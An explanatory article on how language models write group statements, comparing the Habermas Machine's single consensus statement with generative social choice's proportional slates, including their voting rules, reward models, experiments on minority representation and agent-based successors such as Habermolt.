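# Group Statements Written by Language Models: Consensus Versus Proportional Coverage

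## From many opinions to a short text: one statement or several

A group statement is a short text that expresses a position a whole group can endorse. Committees have long written such texts by hand, and since 2022 researchers have also used language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to write them. Each member of the group answers an open question, usually in a paragraph. The model then turns the answers into one short text, or a handful of them, to represent the whole group.

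Two lines of research turn many opinions into a short text, with different aims. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) present the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that drafts a single statement for the whole group to endorse. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the theorist who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) instead want a slate, which is a fixed number of statements that each represent an equal share of the people. They aim for proportional coverage, meaning that every sufficiently large group with a shared view has a statement that expresses it, and larger groups have more statements.

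Suppose thirty households share a courtyard, and the managing agent asks what to do with it. Eighteen want plants, though some of them mean vegetables, some trees and some a lawn. Six want covered bicycle parking, and six want to keep parking their cars there. Someone writing one statement for all thirty would look for wording that everybody could sign, perhaps that the courtyard should be more pleasant and that nobody should lose access they depend on. All thirty might agree with that, but the agent still wouldn't know what to build. The hope behind writing a single statement is that a more skilled drafter might find a compromise that no household had proposed but most could live with, such as planting the sunny half and putting bicycle racks and a few parking spaces in the other.

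Someone writing five statements would give one to every six households. The gardeners get three, for vegetables, trees and lawn, and the cyclists and drivers get one each. Every camp's view is now represented, but the statements contradict each other, and somebody still has to choose. Small groups can also miss out. If only two households wanted a chicken coop, they would be too few to get their own statement.

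### Voting on texts that nobody has written yet

Social choice is the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one collective decision. A voting rule is a procedure that takes everyone's votes and returns one or more winners. The theory normally starts from a short list of options fixed in advance, and Fish and colleagues use the 2016 Brexit referendum to illustrate the drawback. Voters could choose only the status quo or a clean break, even if an intermediate option would have had far more support.

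An open question has no list of options to vote on, because any paragraph of English is a possible answer. Fish and colleagues argue that language models can help by writing options that no participant thought of, and by predicting from what a person has written how that person would judge a text they haven't seen.

Votes can take the form of ratings or rankings, and the choice between them matters for minorities. A rating is a score for one statement on its own, say from 1 to 7. A ranking only puts statements in order. Take three people and two statements. Ann and Bob each give statement A a 7 and statement B a 5, while Cath gives A a 1 and B a 4. By average rating A wins, 5 to about 4.7. If what counts is the least satisfied person, B wins easily, since its lowest score is 4 and A's is 1. Economists call a formula for combining individual scores in this way a social welfare function, and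 one family of them runs between the two verdicts:

$$W_p = \left(\frac{s_1^p + s_2^p + \dots + s_n^p}{n}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $s_1$ to $s_n$ are the scores of the *n* people, and $p$, which is never above 1, sets how much inequality counts against a statement. At $p = 1$ the formula gives the plain average, the "utilitarian" rule. As $p$ falls, low scores weigh more, and in the limit only the lowest score matters. That last rule bears the name of John Rawls, the philosopher who judged arrangements by how they leave the worst-off. (At $p = 0$ the formula above breaks down, and the geometric mean takes its place.)

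People can exaggerate their ratings, though. If Cath reports a 7 for B instead of her honest 4, B's average rises to about 5.7 and B wins. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) raise this problem in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, and they also doubt that one person's 7 means the same as another's. Rankings prevent this particular tactic, because Cath already ranks B first and can't move it any higher. Ann and Bob both rank A first, so A wins a majority vote. But that vote ignores the strength of Cath's dislike, which the Rawlsian rule would have taken into account.

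The words "majority" and "minority" also mean different things in the two lines of work. The Habermas Machine experiments mostly use groups of five. Each member rates their agreement with a position such as "taxes are too high", and the minority is the one or two people on the smaller side. A slate is meant to represent any large enough group that shares a view, without dividing people into two sides. With a hundred people and five statements, twenty are enough, whatever the other eighty think.

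### Teaching a model to write for a group

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning means training it further on a smaller set of examples chosen for a particular job. A reward model is a related program that outputs a score rather than text. In this field, the score usually predicts how much a particular person would like a particular statement.

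Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, combined these parts to write consensus statements. Working at DeepMind, they recruited 3,211 people in the United Kingdom, in 746 small groups, and asked them questions such as whether to tax unhealthy foods and sugary drinks. Participants wrote their opinions, a 70-billion-parameter model called Chinchilla drafted candidate statements from them, and the same participants rated each draft for quality and for their own agreement. The researchers fine-tuned the writing model on drafts with an average quality of 6 or more out of 7, ignoring agreement at this stage so that the drafts would continue to take a variety of stances. They used the agreement ratings to train the reward model, which takes the question, one person's opinion and one statement, and predicts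 that person's agreement. To produce a consensus statement, the writing model generates sixteen candidates, the reward model predicts each member's agreement with each candidate, and the system selects the one with the highest average prediction.

Groups preferred these statements to those of the same base model, prompted but not fine-tuned, more than 70% of the time. In a harder comparison, participants preferred the best of the model's statements to their favourite among the other members' written opinions in 65% of cases. That is a decent margin, although the members were arguing for their own views and had no reason to write for agreement.

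About half of the questions divided the group that discussed them. In roughly 41% of those divided rounds, the model produced a statement that every member at least somewhat agreed with. In the rest, at least one member did not agree, so a statement labeled "consensus" may not have the whole group's support.

A model could also do well by writing platitudes that would please any group. To check for this, Bakker and colleagues silently withheld one or two of the five opinions from the model for some of the statements. The people left out agreed less with the result, by 0.47 of a point on the seven-point scale, but rated its quality about the same as everyone else did. So the statements depend on whose opinions the model receives. But the difference in agreement is modest given that these people had no input, which suggests that much of the agreement came from wording that would have suited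 them anyway.

The researchers compared the utilitarian welfare function with more egalitarian ones, including the Rawlsian, and found no reliable change in average agreement or in the agreement of the most dissatisfied member. The case of Ann, Bob and Cath shows that the choice of welfare function can matter a great deal in principle, but only if the candidate statements please different people. Sixteen drafts written by one model from one set of opinions may be too similar for the choice to matter.

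### Endorsed, included, accurately stated

Bakker and colleagues print one example, picked at random from statements on divisive questions that were each based on three opinions. The question was whether to lower the speed limit on roads. The first participant wanted to keep the higher limits but reduce some lower ones, such as 30 mph in built-up areas, and enforce them better. The second wanted lower limits because slower driving would cut pollution, save fuel, release fewer tyre particles and kill fewer people. The third thought the limits were mainly fine and approved of reductions near schools and parks. According to the model's statement, current limits are appropriate, enforcement should be stricter, particularly near schools, and people should learn more about the consequences of speeding, such as its effects on fuel use and pollution.

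There are three separate questions about how the second participant, the clearest dissenter, fared, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

1. Does the dissenter endorse the text?
2. Do the dissenter's views appear in it?
3. Does it state those views accurately?

The example includes no ratings, so it doesn't show whether participants endorsed the statement. The result is mixed on appearance, because the statement mentions fuel and pollution but omits the demand for lower limits. It does badly on accuracy. The dissenter offered fuel and pollution as reasons to change the limit, and the model turned them into a topic for educating drivers under the existing one. The statement also omits the first participant's call to reduce the 30 mph limit, even though that person was not obviously in the minority.

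Endorsement does not always accompany the other two. People may agree with a text that omits their view because they like the rest of it or have changed their minds. Tessler and colleagues suggest that members may also accept a statement as the outcome of a fair process while still disagreeing with part of it. People may withhold endorsement from a text even when it includes their view and describes it correctly. For example, someone who wants lower limits could refuse to endorse "most of us want to keep the limits, and some of us want to lower them" as a joint position.

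Scores also depend on how researchers word the question. In the Habermas Machine experiments, the endorsement question was "do you personally agree with this statement?" In the slate research on abortion, Fish and colleagues asked how well a summary captured the participant's viewpoint, on a scale from "very poorly" to "exceptionally". A vague sentence about compassion for everyone involved could earn "strongly agree" on the first and "poorly" on the second, so high scores from the two lines of research do not mean the same thing. The slate question comes closer to measuring accuracy, but it covers only how well the text captures each participant's own view, not whether it is fair to anyone else.

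To find out whether minority views appear in a group statement, researchers can ask outside readers or measure the text with an embedding. A text embedding is a list of numbers that represents a passage, built so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Tessler and colleagues turned each opinion and each group statement into a list of 768 numbers, worked out which direction runs from "disagree" to "agree" on the question, and measured where each text fell along it. From those positions they estimated the minority weight, the share of a group statement's position that comes from minority members' opinions. Because this measures only stance, a statement could move towards the minority by using milder wording, without including any of the minority's reasons.

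Checking a statement's accuracy, or fidelity, requires someone to compare it with what people wrote. The 2022 training method does not do this directly. Bakker and colleagues distinguish a summary, which has to match its source, from a consensus statement, which has to win the approval of particular people. Training for approval discourages a distortion only to the extent that the people it affects notice it and rate the statement lower. Readers outside the group cannot notice it because they never saw the opinions. Bakker and colleagues also warn that someone might present a consensus text as unanimous and so misrepresent the minority.

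### From 2022 to the present

Bakker and colleagues released their paper in November 2022. *Generative Social Choice* followed in September 2023 and credits the DeepMind work as a source of inspiration. It differs by allowing several statements and by first proving what a procedure guarantees if the language model answers every request perfectly, then testing how well a real model answers. In the first version, a person either approved a statement or did not, and the tests used three existing datasets. The March 2025 version replaces approvals with graded ratings, adopts a new definition of fair representation to suit them, and reports a study of 100 US residents' views on abortion. Theorems and experiments from one version may be missing from the other.

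The Habermas Machine paper appeared in *Science* on 18 October 2024 and reported experiments with 5,734 participants. Like the 2022 system, it paired a writing model with a reward model that predicts each member's preferences. It replaced averaging predicted ratings with a simulated election based on predicted rankings, and it let members criticise a first statement so that the system could revise it.

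David Parkes, a computer scientist at Harvard, co-wrote both the *Science* paper and *Generative Social Choice*. The two aims therefore don't belong to rival groups of researchers, and neither paper is a reply to the other.

Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) continue the work on slates in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, a sequel to *Generative Social Choice*. They introduce PROSE, the Proportional Slate Engine, which limits the total number of words rather than the number of statements. In their slides, they describe the goal as letting any given percentage of users "control" about the same percentage of the words. Voting theorists have begun to treat text as a subject in its own right. *Social Choice with Text* (Grandi, Bredereck and colleagues, 2026) sets out a research agenda for collective decisions that use text-processing algorithms.

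## How the Habermas Machine writes one statement

The members of a Habermas Machine group never talk to one another. Each member writes to the machine privately, and it sends everyone the same drafts. Professional mediators call this caucus mediation, in which a go-between meets each party separately and then proposes something they might all accept.

### One round, in order

In Tessler and colleagues' experiments, groups of about five people spent roughly an hour on three questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A round on one question took about fifteen minutes. Participants knew that an algorithm was writing the group statements.

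1. Each person had five minutes to write an opinion of 10 to 200 words. The average was 65 words, usually a position and a reason for it.
2. The machine wrote a small set of group statements from these opinions, normally four.
3. Everyone rated each statement for agreement and for quality, and ranked the set. A voting rule turned the rankings into a winner.
4. Each person wrote a critique of the winner, again in private.
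5. The machine wrote a new set of statements from the critiques, the original opinions and the first winner. People rated and ranked these too, and the same rule picked a revised winner.
6. Each person said which of the two winners they preferred, and answered a short survey about whether their view had changed.

To produce one statement, the writing model, a fine-tuned version of the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, samples sixteen candidates. The personalised reward model, a smaller Chinchilla with 1.4 billion parameters, then scores each candidate for how much each member would agree with it. The machine turns each member's scores into a predicted ranking and applies a voting method called the Schulze rule to these rankings to pick the winner. It repeats this procedure for each of the four statements that people see, so it drafts sixty-four candidates in total. Designers can change the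 number of candidates per statement, and Tessler and colleagues give thirty-two as an example in their 2026 paper.

### The voting rule and near-identical drafts

The Schulze rule compares statements two at a time. If more people rank A above B than B above A, A wins that pairing, and a statement that wins all its pairings wins the election. Sometimes no statement does, because majorities can form a cycle: A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The rule then uses chains of wins that lead from one statement to another. A chain's strength is the strength of its narrowest win, and the rule prefers A to B if the strongest chain from A to B is stronger than the strongest chain from B to A.

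Tessler and colleagues wanted a rule that satisfies independence of clones. Clones are candidates that every voter ranks next to each other, with no other candidate in between. Under such a rule, adding another clone to a set can't change whether the set beats a candidate outside it. They wanted this property because sixteen samples from one model with one prompt are likely to include near-copies, and nobody controls how many copies each position gets.

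Suppose five neighbours are choosing between statements about their courtyard. Three want planting and two want bicycle parking. If the model writes one statement for each option, planting wins 3 to 2. But suppose it writes three slightly different versions of the planting statement, and each supporter of planting prefers a different one. If only first choices count, each planting version gets one vote and the bicycle statement wins with two.

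Awarding points by rank has the opposite fault. This time the model writes one planting statement and three bicycle statements. A first place earns three points, a second place two and a third place one. All three planters rank planting first, so it scores 9. But they also rank the same bicycle draft second, as the least bad of the three, and both cyclists rank it first, so it scores 12 and wins. In both cases the cyclists win because of how many drafts the model wrote for each side. Under the Schulze rule, every planting draft beats every bicycle draft 3 to 2, so planting wins both elections.

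The guarantee covers only exact clones. If one neighbour ranks a bicycle statement between two planting drafts, the drafts are no longer clones and their number can affect the result again. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, call the property brittle for this reason. They also object to its effect when it does hold. In their example, a model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If voters see the neutral statements as interchangeable, all 99 count as a single option, and a slight majority preference for the insult makes it the winner. The Habermas Machine's designers treat the number of copies as noise, but Chooi and colleagues think it is informative because a statement that the model almost never writes is probably a fringe one. Their objection is part of a wider complaint that the Schulze rule lets a slight majority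 override a minority.

According to the online explainer *habermas machine*, which draws on the paper's supplementary materials, the Schulze rule was also chosen because it is robust to strategic voting. This matters when people rank the four finalists. The simulated election uses predicted rankings, so participants can't vote strategically in it, but they could still try to influence the predictions by writing more extreme opinions than they hold.

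### How the two models learned

Bakker and colleagues trained the 2022 system in two passes. In each round, the model wrote statements from three, four or all five of the group's opinions. In the first pass, it wrote two statements for each of these three cases, because there was no reward model yet to rank drafts. In the second, it wrote sixteen for each case, and the researchers kept two, each ranked first by a welfare function that gave a different weight to the worst-off participants. Participants rated all six resulting statements, some written without using their own opinion. The reward model learned from the fifteen possible pairs of these ratings to predict which statement in a pair a given person would rate higher. The researchers dropped tied pairs and excluded people who gave inconsistent answers when they rated the same statements twice. The trained system normally picked the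 statement with the highest average predicted score.

Training on pairs creates a problem for combining people's scores. The data might show that Cath prefers B to A, but not whether her scores should be higher or lower overall than Ann's. Adding two points to every one of Cath's scores leaves all her comparisons unchanged. The utilitarian rule's choice also stays the same, because every candidate's average rises equally. The Rawlsian rule's choice can change, because it depends on the lowest score in the group and the extra points can change whose score that is. Bakker and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed comparable scores for simplicity. This may be another reason why their experiments found no reliable difference between the welfare functions.

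Rankings avoid the problem, because they use only the order of each person's scores. For the Habermas Machine, Tessler and colleagues collected people's rankings of the machine's statements and converted each ranking into pairs, six for a ranking of four. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula that turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

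Here $r_a$ and $r_b$ are the scores that the reward model gives statements *a* and *b* for one person. Equal scores mean each statement has a 50% chance of being preferred, and a gap of one point gives the higher-scoring statement a chance of about 73%. Training adjusts the model to maximize the probability it assigns to the preferences people reported. As a side task, the researchers trained it to sort statements into high and low quality.

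According to *habermas machine*, the researchers fine-tuned the writing model to imitate highly rated statements. They did this in three passes, with new participants each time. Each pass used about 5,000 examples and kept only statements with an average quality rating above 5 out of 7. The top statements from earlier passes were reused in later ones. The same model writes both the first drafts and the revisions. The training data came from 2,473 people in 578 groups, who discussed 1,630 questions. Chinchilla also wrote the questions, based on 175 examples by the researchers, who then vetted the results.

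One model learned to write statements that people rated as good, and the other learned to predict which statements people would prefer. Neither training target gives extra weight to members in the minority. As in the 2022 system, neither involves checking a statement against the opinions it is based on.

### Where a minority can change the text

Minority members first influence the text through their opinions, which are included in the writing model's prompt along with everyone else's. Nothing forces the drafts to use them. Tessler and colleagues say in their 2026 paper that they built in no mechanism to make the drafts diverse or representative, and only stopped the model from submitting the same text twice. They write that the drafts would ideally mirror the spread of views in the group. If a concern appears in none of the drafts, voting cannot add it to the first group statement.

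The simulated election gives each member one equal vote. In a group that splits three to two, the minority loses whenever all three majority members prefer the same draft in a pairing. If the three are divided between the two drafts, the minority's votes decide the result, so the minority can get a draft chosen that grants one of its points.

This works only if the predicted votes are right. The 2026 paper warns that a reward model may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or have trouble putting their views into words. Participants can't see the simulated election, so they can't tell when the model gets their vote wrong. Tessler and colleagues suggest letting people see and correct their predicted rankings, or asking a person for more detail when the model's prediction is uncertain.

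Members then rank the four finalists themselves, which can correct some of these errors but not all. If the reward model mispredicts a member's preferences in the same way every time, that member's preferred drafts will have lost all four simulated elections.

Critiques are a dissenter's most direct way to influence the text, because the dissenter can see the winning statement and name what is missing or wrong. The writing model uses the critiques to draft the revisions, and the reward model uses them to predict the new rankings. Majority members also write critiques, but they usually have fewer objections. In the experiments, revised statements moved towards the minority on average.

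Designers could also change the system in the minority's favour. Tessler and colleagues point out that a different voting rule could explicitly give minority votes more weight. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) suggests instead asking the model to describe where the group disagrees.

### A session on compulsory voting

*habermas machine* summarises a session on whether voting should be compulsory, which the supplementary materials include in full. The researchers used this session to compare four versions of the system, each of which wrote one statement. The versions were the complete machine, one with the fine-tuned writing model but no simulated election, one with the election but no fine-tuning, and the original model with a prompt.

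Five people gave their opinions on compulsory voting, and the statement from the complete machine won the first vote. It said that compulsory voting might have benefits but mainly argued against it. It also proposed that the government invest in ways to raise turnout without coercion, which none of the five had suggested.

A skilled human drafter might find this sort of compromise, and the group ranked it first. It is less satisfactory as a record of what the five people thought, because no member had proposed the policy it presents as the group's position. The members did have a chance to object to it, but a reader of the final text wouldn't know that.

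After the critiques, the four new statements differed from the first winner only in minor details. This time the version without a simulated election won. By then Participant 1 had stopped taking part, for unknown reasons. In the final survey, four of the five participants opposed government fines for not voting, and the explainer lists Participant 1 as still disagreeing. One session can't show how the machine usually behaves, but this one does show a practical weakness in relying on critiques, since the dissenter has to stay to the end.

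### Newer models, and agents in place of people

Chinchilla was already an old model when the *Science* paper came out in 2024, so Tessler and colleagues also tested how well Gemini 1.5 Pro, then a leading Google model, predicted people's rankings. They prompted it without further training and compared it with the much smaller fine-tuned reward model. *habermas machine* reports two methods. In one, they gave Gemini the question and a person's opinion and asked it to rank the candidates. In the other, they ranked the candidates by the probability Gemini assigned to their wording. Both methods did better than chance but significantly worse than the reward model.

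That result is from 2024. Gemini 1.5 Pro is now several generations old, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well a current model would predict rankings from a prompt alone. It also tested Gemini mainly as a judge of statements. The method based on probable wording was meant as a proxy for Gemini's ability to write them, but it is a rather indirect one.

*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) includes a rebuilt Habermas Machine for comparison, with Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, as the writer. The experiment varied the number of candidates from 1 to 50 and scored the results by "egalitarian perplexity", a measure based on how improbable a text is to a language model, where lower is better. The rebuilt machine scored 15.54 with one candidate, 15.55 with fifty, and somewhat worse in between. There is no election with only one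 candidate, so the election added nothing on this measure. A simpler method, which generates several drafts and keeps the best-scoring one, did better at every number of candidates. In the original experiments with human participants, however, the simulated election contributed more than any other component to how strongly groups endorsed the statements. I would trust the human ratings more, because perplexity is a poor substitute for asking people whether they agree.

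*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, May 2026) goes further and replaces the participants with AI agents. It describes Habermolt, a public website where the agents deliberate for the people they represent. Michiel Bakker, who led the 2022 work and co-led the Habermas Machine project, is a co-author. Each agent interviews its user and keeps notes on the user's views. At intervals the user sets, it looks through the open deliberations, joins those it has enough notes for, and writes an opinion on the user's behalf. The agents also write the candidate statements, whereas in the Habermas Machine one central model drafts them all. Each agent ranks the candidates, and the Schulze rule picks the winner.

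There are no rounds. When someone adds a new statement, the site places it in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents next update, then recalculates the winner. Users can edit their agent's notes, opinions, rankings and statements at any time, and these edits take the place of critiques.

Delegation can weaken a minority before any vote takes place if the agents write much the same opinion whoever they represent. Low and colleagues found signs of this when they used text embeddings to measure how similar the opinions in each deliberation were. Similarity was 0.745 for opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone, against 0.649 for those written after an interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with the same phrase. The comparison is rough because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who do an interview may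 differ from those who don't.

The researchers also compared ten ways of producing one statement, using the opinions from ten deliberations. Gemini 3 Flash, the model that runs the site, produced all the new drafts and rankings, and GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as judges. To measure representativeness, a judge read each agent's profile and opinion, then chose between the method's statement and a baseline written in a single model call. A method's score is the share of these comparisons it won. To measure actionability, the judges rated from 1 to 5 how close the statement came to a usable policy.

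| Method | Representativeness (GPT, Claude) | Actionability (GPT, Claude) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: one model call | 0.50, 0.50 | 1.8, 1.4 |
| One model call, with a request to be specific | 0.26, 0.87 | 3.9, 2.9 |
| Habermolt: agents write and rank, Schulze rule | 0.62, 0.93 | 2.2, 1.5 |
| One model writes 15 varied candidates, agents rank | 0.24, 0.36 | 2.3, 1.8 |
| The same, with candidates that favour distinctive minority positions | 0.14, 0.23 | 1.9, 1.3 |

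Low and colleagues conclude that more actionable statements are less representative, because naming a deadline or a responsible body loses some supporters. The table only partly supports this. The two judges' results differ sharply for the specific statement, which wins 26% of comparisons under one judge and 87% under the other. Their results are closer for the last two rows, where a central model writes and the participants' agents choose, as in the Habermas Machine. Those methods lost to a single model call, and asking for minority positions made the result worse. However, no person rated any of these statements, and ten deliberations is a small sample.

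Habermolt relies on its users to catch misrepresentation, but only 8 of the 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion had ever revised one. A correction to an agent's notes applies only to future deliberations, so opinions the agent has already submitted elsewhere don't change unless the user finds and edits each one.

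## How generative social choice writes a slate

Nobody can prove much about what a language model will write, so Fish and colleagues prove their guarantees for a model that answers a few precisely defined requests, called queries, without error. They test separately how close a real model comes to this.

The proofs don't depend on any particular model, so they stay valid when a better one comes out, and the better model should come closer to what they assume. The experiments can also guide the theory, because there is little point in designing a procedure around a query that no model can answer. The weak point is that a guarantee that needs perfect answers could fail when the answers are slightly wrong. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia worked on this problem in their 2025 sequel.

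### Two kinds of query

The procedure starts with only a list of participants and the number of statements to write. It can get information about the participants' views only through queries.

A discriminative query, DISC(*i*, α), returns the rating that person *i* would give statement α. A generative query, GEN(*S*, *r*), returns a new statement for a set of people *S*. Out of every possible statement on the topic, it returns the one whose *r*-th highest rating among those people is as high as it can be:

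$$\text{GEN}(S, r) = \underset{\alpha \in \mathcal{U}}{\arg\max}\; \max_{(r)} \{u_i(\alpha) : i \in S\}$$

Here $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of all possible statements, $u_i(\alpha)$ is person *i*'s rating of α, and $\max_{(r)}$ picks out the *r*-th highest rating. Suppose six neighbours would rate three statements about their courtyard as follows, on a scale from 0 to 6:

| Statement | Ratings, highest first | Highest (r = 1) | Third highest (r = 3) | Lowest (r = 6) |
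|---|---|---|---|---|
| The courtyard should be a nicer place | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Most of the courtyard should be planted | 5, 5, 5, 4, 1, 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Build raised vegetable beds along the south wall | 6, 4, 2, 1, 0, 0 | 6 | 2 | 0 |

When *r* is 6, the size of the group, only the unhappiest neighbour's rating counts, so the query returns the first statement, a lowest common denominator. When *r* is 1, it returns the vegetable-bed statement, because that matches one neighbour's view exactly. When *r* is 3, it returns the planting statement.

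In that last case the query ignores the other three neighbours' ratings, even if they are all zeros, so a slate can include statements that most people reject. In effect, the query applies the Rawlsian rule to whichever three people are easiest to satisfy together.

GEN also treats one person's 5 as equal to another's, a comparison that the Habermas Machine's designers used rankings to avoid. Only the order of the ratings matters, so stretching everyone's scale in the same way would not change the result. But someone who rarely gives high marks will seldom be among the *r* highest raters of any statement, and so has less influence on what the query returns.

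### Process 1

Fish and colleagues call their basic procedure Process 1. For *n* people and *k* statements, it runs for *k* rounds and finds a statement for *n*/*k* people in each.

1. Take everyone who doesn't have a statement yet, and ask GEN for the statement with the best possible *n*/*k*-th highest rating among them.
2. Add that statement to the slate.
3. Use DISC to find the *n*/*k* remaining people who rate it highest, and assign it to them.
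4. Remove those people and begin the next round with the rest.

If the people don't divide evenly among the statements, the groups formed in early rounds have one more member than those formed later. With 32 people and five statements, the groups have 7, 7, 6, 6 and 6 members.

Thirty households with five statements would form groups of six. Suppose all six cyclists would rate a detailed statement about covered racks 6, while the best statement for any six gardeners has a sixth-highest rating of 5. The cyclists' statement enters the slate first, even though there are eighteen gardeners. Having more than six supporters doesn't help a statement within a round. The gardeners' larger number helps them over several rounds, because after one gardening statement enters, twelve gardeners remain to be covered by later statements.

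Only six households remain in the last round. Because *r* now equals the size of the group, the query has to find one statement for all six, even if they have little in common. Two households that wanted a chicken coop would probably be among them, since no earlier statement fitted them well. The last statement may therefore be vague.

With perfect queries, Process 1 provably achieves balanced justified representation (BJR), a formal version of proportional coverage. The process is based on older rules for electing committees from a fixed list of candidates.

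Each person counts as represented only by the statement Process 1 assigns to them, so Fish and colleagues want each statement to express a whole viewpoint. They considered letting people add up their partial agreement with several statements, but concluded that this would produce slates of vague, inoffensive statements. The same statement may appear twice if two groups have identical views. Designers who don't want to fix *k* in advance can produce slates of several sizes and keep the one that fits best.

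GEN needs information about everyone in *S*, but a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. In each round, Process 2 therefore draws a random sample of all participants, drops those who already have a statement, and generates a new statement from the rest of the sample. It can still use DISC to find the best-matched people in the whole remaining population, because DISC needs information about only one person at a time.

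### GPT-4o in place of the perfect queries

Fish and colleagues built both queries from prompts to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and tested them on opinions about abortion. A hundred US residents answered four open questions and summed up their position in three sentences. They also rated five example statements, which GPT-4o had written without seeing anyone's answers, and explained each rating. Participants took a median of 26 minutes, far longer than members of a Habermas Machine group had.

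For a discriminative query, GPT-4o receives a prompt to help a user complete a survey by guessing the next answer. The prompt lists all the person's written answers, ratings and explanations, then presents the new statement as one more to rate. The person's ratings serve as examples of how they use the scale.

GPT-4o replies with a single digit from 0 to 6, but the program averages all the possible digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. If the model puts 60% on a 5 and 40% on a 4, the predicted rating is 4.6. Fractional ratings reduce ties when Process 1 decides whom to assign to a statement. In tests, the predictions missed the true rating by slightly less than a point on average.

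The generative query was harder. The researchers first asked for the statement in a single call, but the results hardly changed with *r*. A model that doesn't take *r* into account might write much the same text when asked to please twenty people as when asked to please eighty, and Process 1 depends on those texts being different.

They then split the task of answering GEN(*S*, *r*) into two steps, finding *r* people who could agree on something and writing the statement that maximizes the lowest rating any of them would give. When GPT-4o did both in one chain of reasoning, it chose the people poorly but wrote good statements for them. A program can't try every combination of people either, since there are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose 20 people out of 100.

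Boehmer and colleagues later had the same trouble with a November 2024 version of GPT-4o. These results come from a single family of models that newer models have long since overtaken, and the newer ones may be better at finding like-minded people.

### Finding people who might agree

The replacement for the first half of the task begins with GPT-4o summarizing each person's written answers. Each summary lists the points that matter most to the person, the details they mention and relevant facts about their background, and includes an overview of two or three sentences. Fish and colleagues first did this to fit all hundred people's answers into an older model's context window. They kept the step for GPT-4o, which could have read more, because summaries may make the useful information easier to find and reduce bias from people's writing styles. The summaries leave out people's ratings of the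 example statements so that the new statements don't simply imitate the examples.

Summarizing adds a step at which an opinion can change. GPT-4o predicts ratings from people's own words, but it writes the statements from the summaries. If a summary drops a qualification, GPT-4o can't recover it when writing a statement. The loss might still show up as a lower predicted rating for that person.

Next, the program picks 50 points at random from the summaries, and GPT-4o scores how well each point matches each participant's opinion, from 1 (strongly against) to 7 (strongly aligned), with 4 meaning neutral or unknown. The program treats each participant's 50 scores as a position in a 50-dimensional space, so people with similar scores are close together.

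Random selection favours points that many people make. A concern that only two participants raised may not be among the fifty, and then the scores can't group those two by that shared concern.

The program forms groups in two ways. Balanced *k*-means clustering divides everyone not yet assigned to a statement into clusters of *n*/*k* people who are near one another. With a hundred people and five statements, this gives five clusters of twenty in the first round, four in the second, and one in the last. The program also picks people at random and groups each with their nearest neighbours, making two groups of five and two of ten in every round. People in these smaller groups should have more in common, which should lead to more specific statements.

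GPT-4o writes one statement for each group, which gives up to nine new drafts in the first round and five in the last. Unused drafts from earlier rounds remain candidates. DISC then predicts how each person still without a statement would rate every draft, and the draft with the best *r*-th highest rating is added to the slate. It is assigned to the people with the highest predicted ratings for it, whether or not they belonged to the group it came from. A person can therefore be assigned a statement that GPT-4o wrote without reading anything about them.

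### Consensus writing inside each group

To produce a group's statement, the model is prompted to write a paragraph that all members would agree with. The prompt defines success by "how satisfied the least satisfied user is". Each statement in the slate is therefore still a consensus statement, but for a cluster of similar people instead of the whole population. Bakker and colleagues had fine-tuned a model to write consensus statements for up to five people. Generative social choice uses a general-purpose model for up to twenty, with only a prompt.

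GPT-4o first lists the views that several members share, then their disagreements, and then considers how to treat each aspect of the topic. The statement must include whatever everyone agrees on. It should also include a point that most members support and the others don't mention, if the others can reasonably be assumed to agree. Where members fundamentally disagree, the statement must leave the matter out unless GPT-4o can find wording that suits them all.

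Finally, the model writes a statement in the voice of a made-up person who holds exactly the selected beliefs. The statement has to use phrases such as "I think" and must not mention the other users or hint that opinions vary. In early tests, GPT-4o sometimes called abortion a sensitive and controversial topic without taking a position, so the researchers added a filter to remove such drafts. The filter removed none in the abortion study.

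These instructions make the statements clear but less faithful to members' views. Each group's statement is written in one confident voice, so a reader can't tell where its members disagreed. The rule about silent members also lets the model attribute to people a view they never expressed. A single statement for everyone has both problems too, but clustering should reduce them because similar people disagree about less.

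*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* criticises high-level prompting as harder to verify than applying a fairness rule to each piece of text as the model generates it. In the slate method, the predicted ratings offer some protection against poor drafts, since a draft that fails to please its group is unlikely to win, but this protection depends on how accurate the predictions are.

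### How the abortion slate came together

The first two statements that Process 1 chose favour legal abortion. GPT-4o wrote the first for a nearest-neighbour group of ten and the second for a balanced cluster. The third says that abortion should be illegal in most cases. GPT-4o wrote it in the first round, for a balanced cluster of twenty, but it was not chosen until the third round. It was still available then because the process keeps unchosen drafts from earlier rounds. The fourth statement, also written for a balanced cluster, strongly favours legal abortion.

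The fifth statement had to serve the remaining twenty people, though GPT-4o wrote it for only ten of them. It rejects abortion as a form of birth control and calls for better education to prevent unwanted pregnancies. It would allow abortion when the mother's life is in danger and, early in pregnancy, after rape or incest. As Fish and colleagues point out, it takes no position on whether abortion should be legal in other circumstances. The text alone doesn't show whether this reflects a moderate view or a disagreement among the ten people, which the model had been instructed to leave out.

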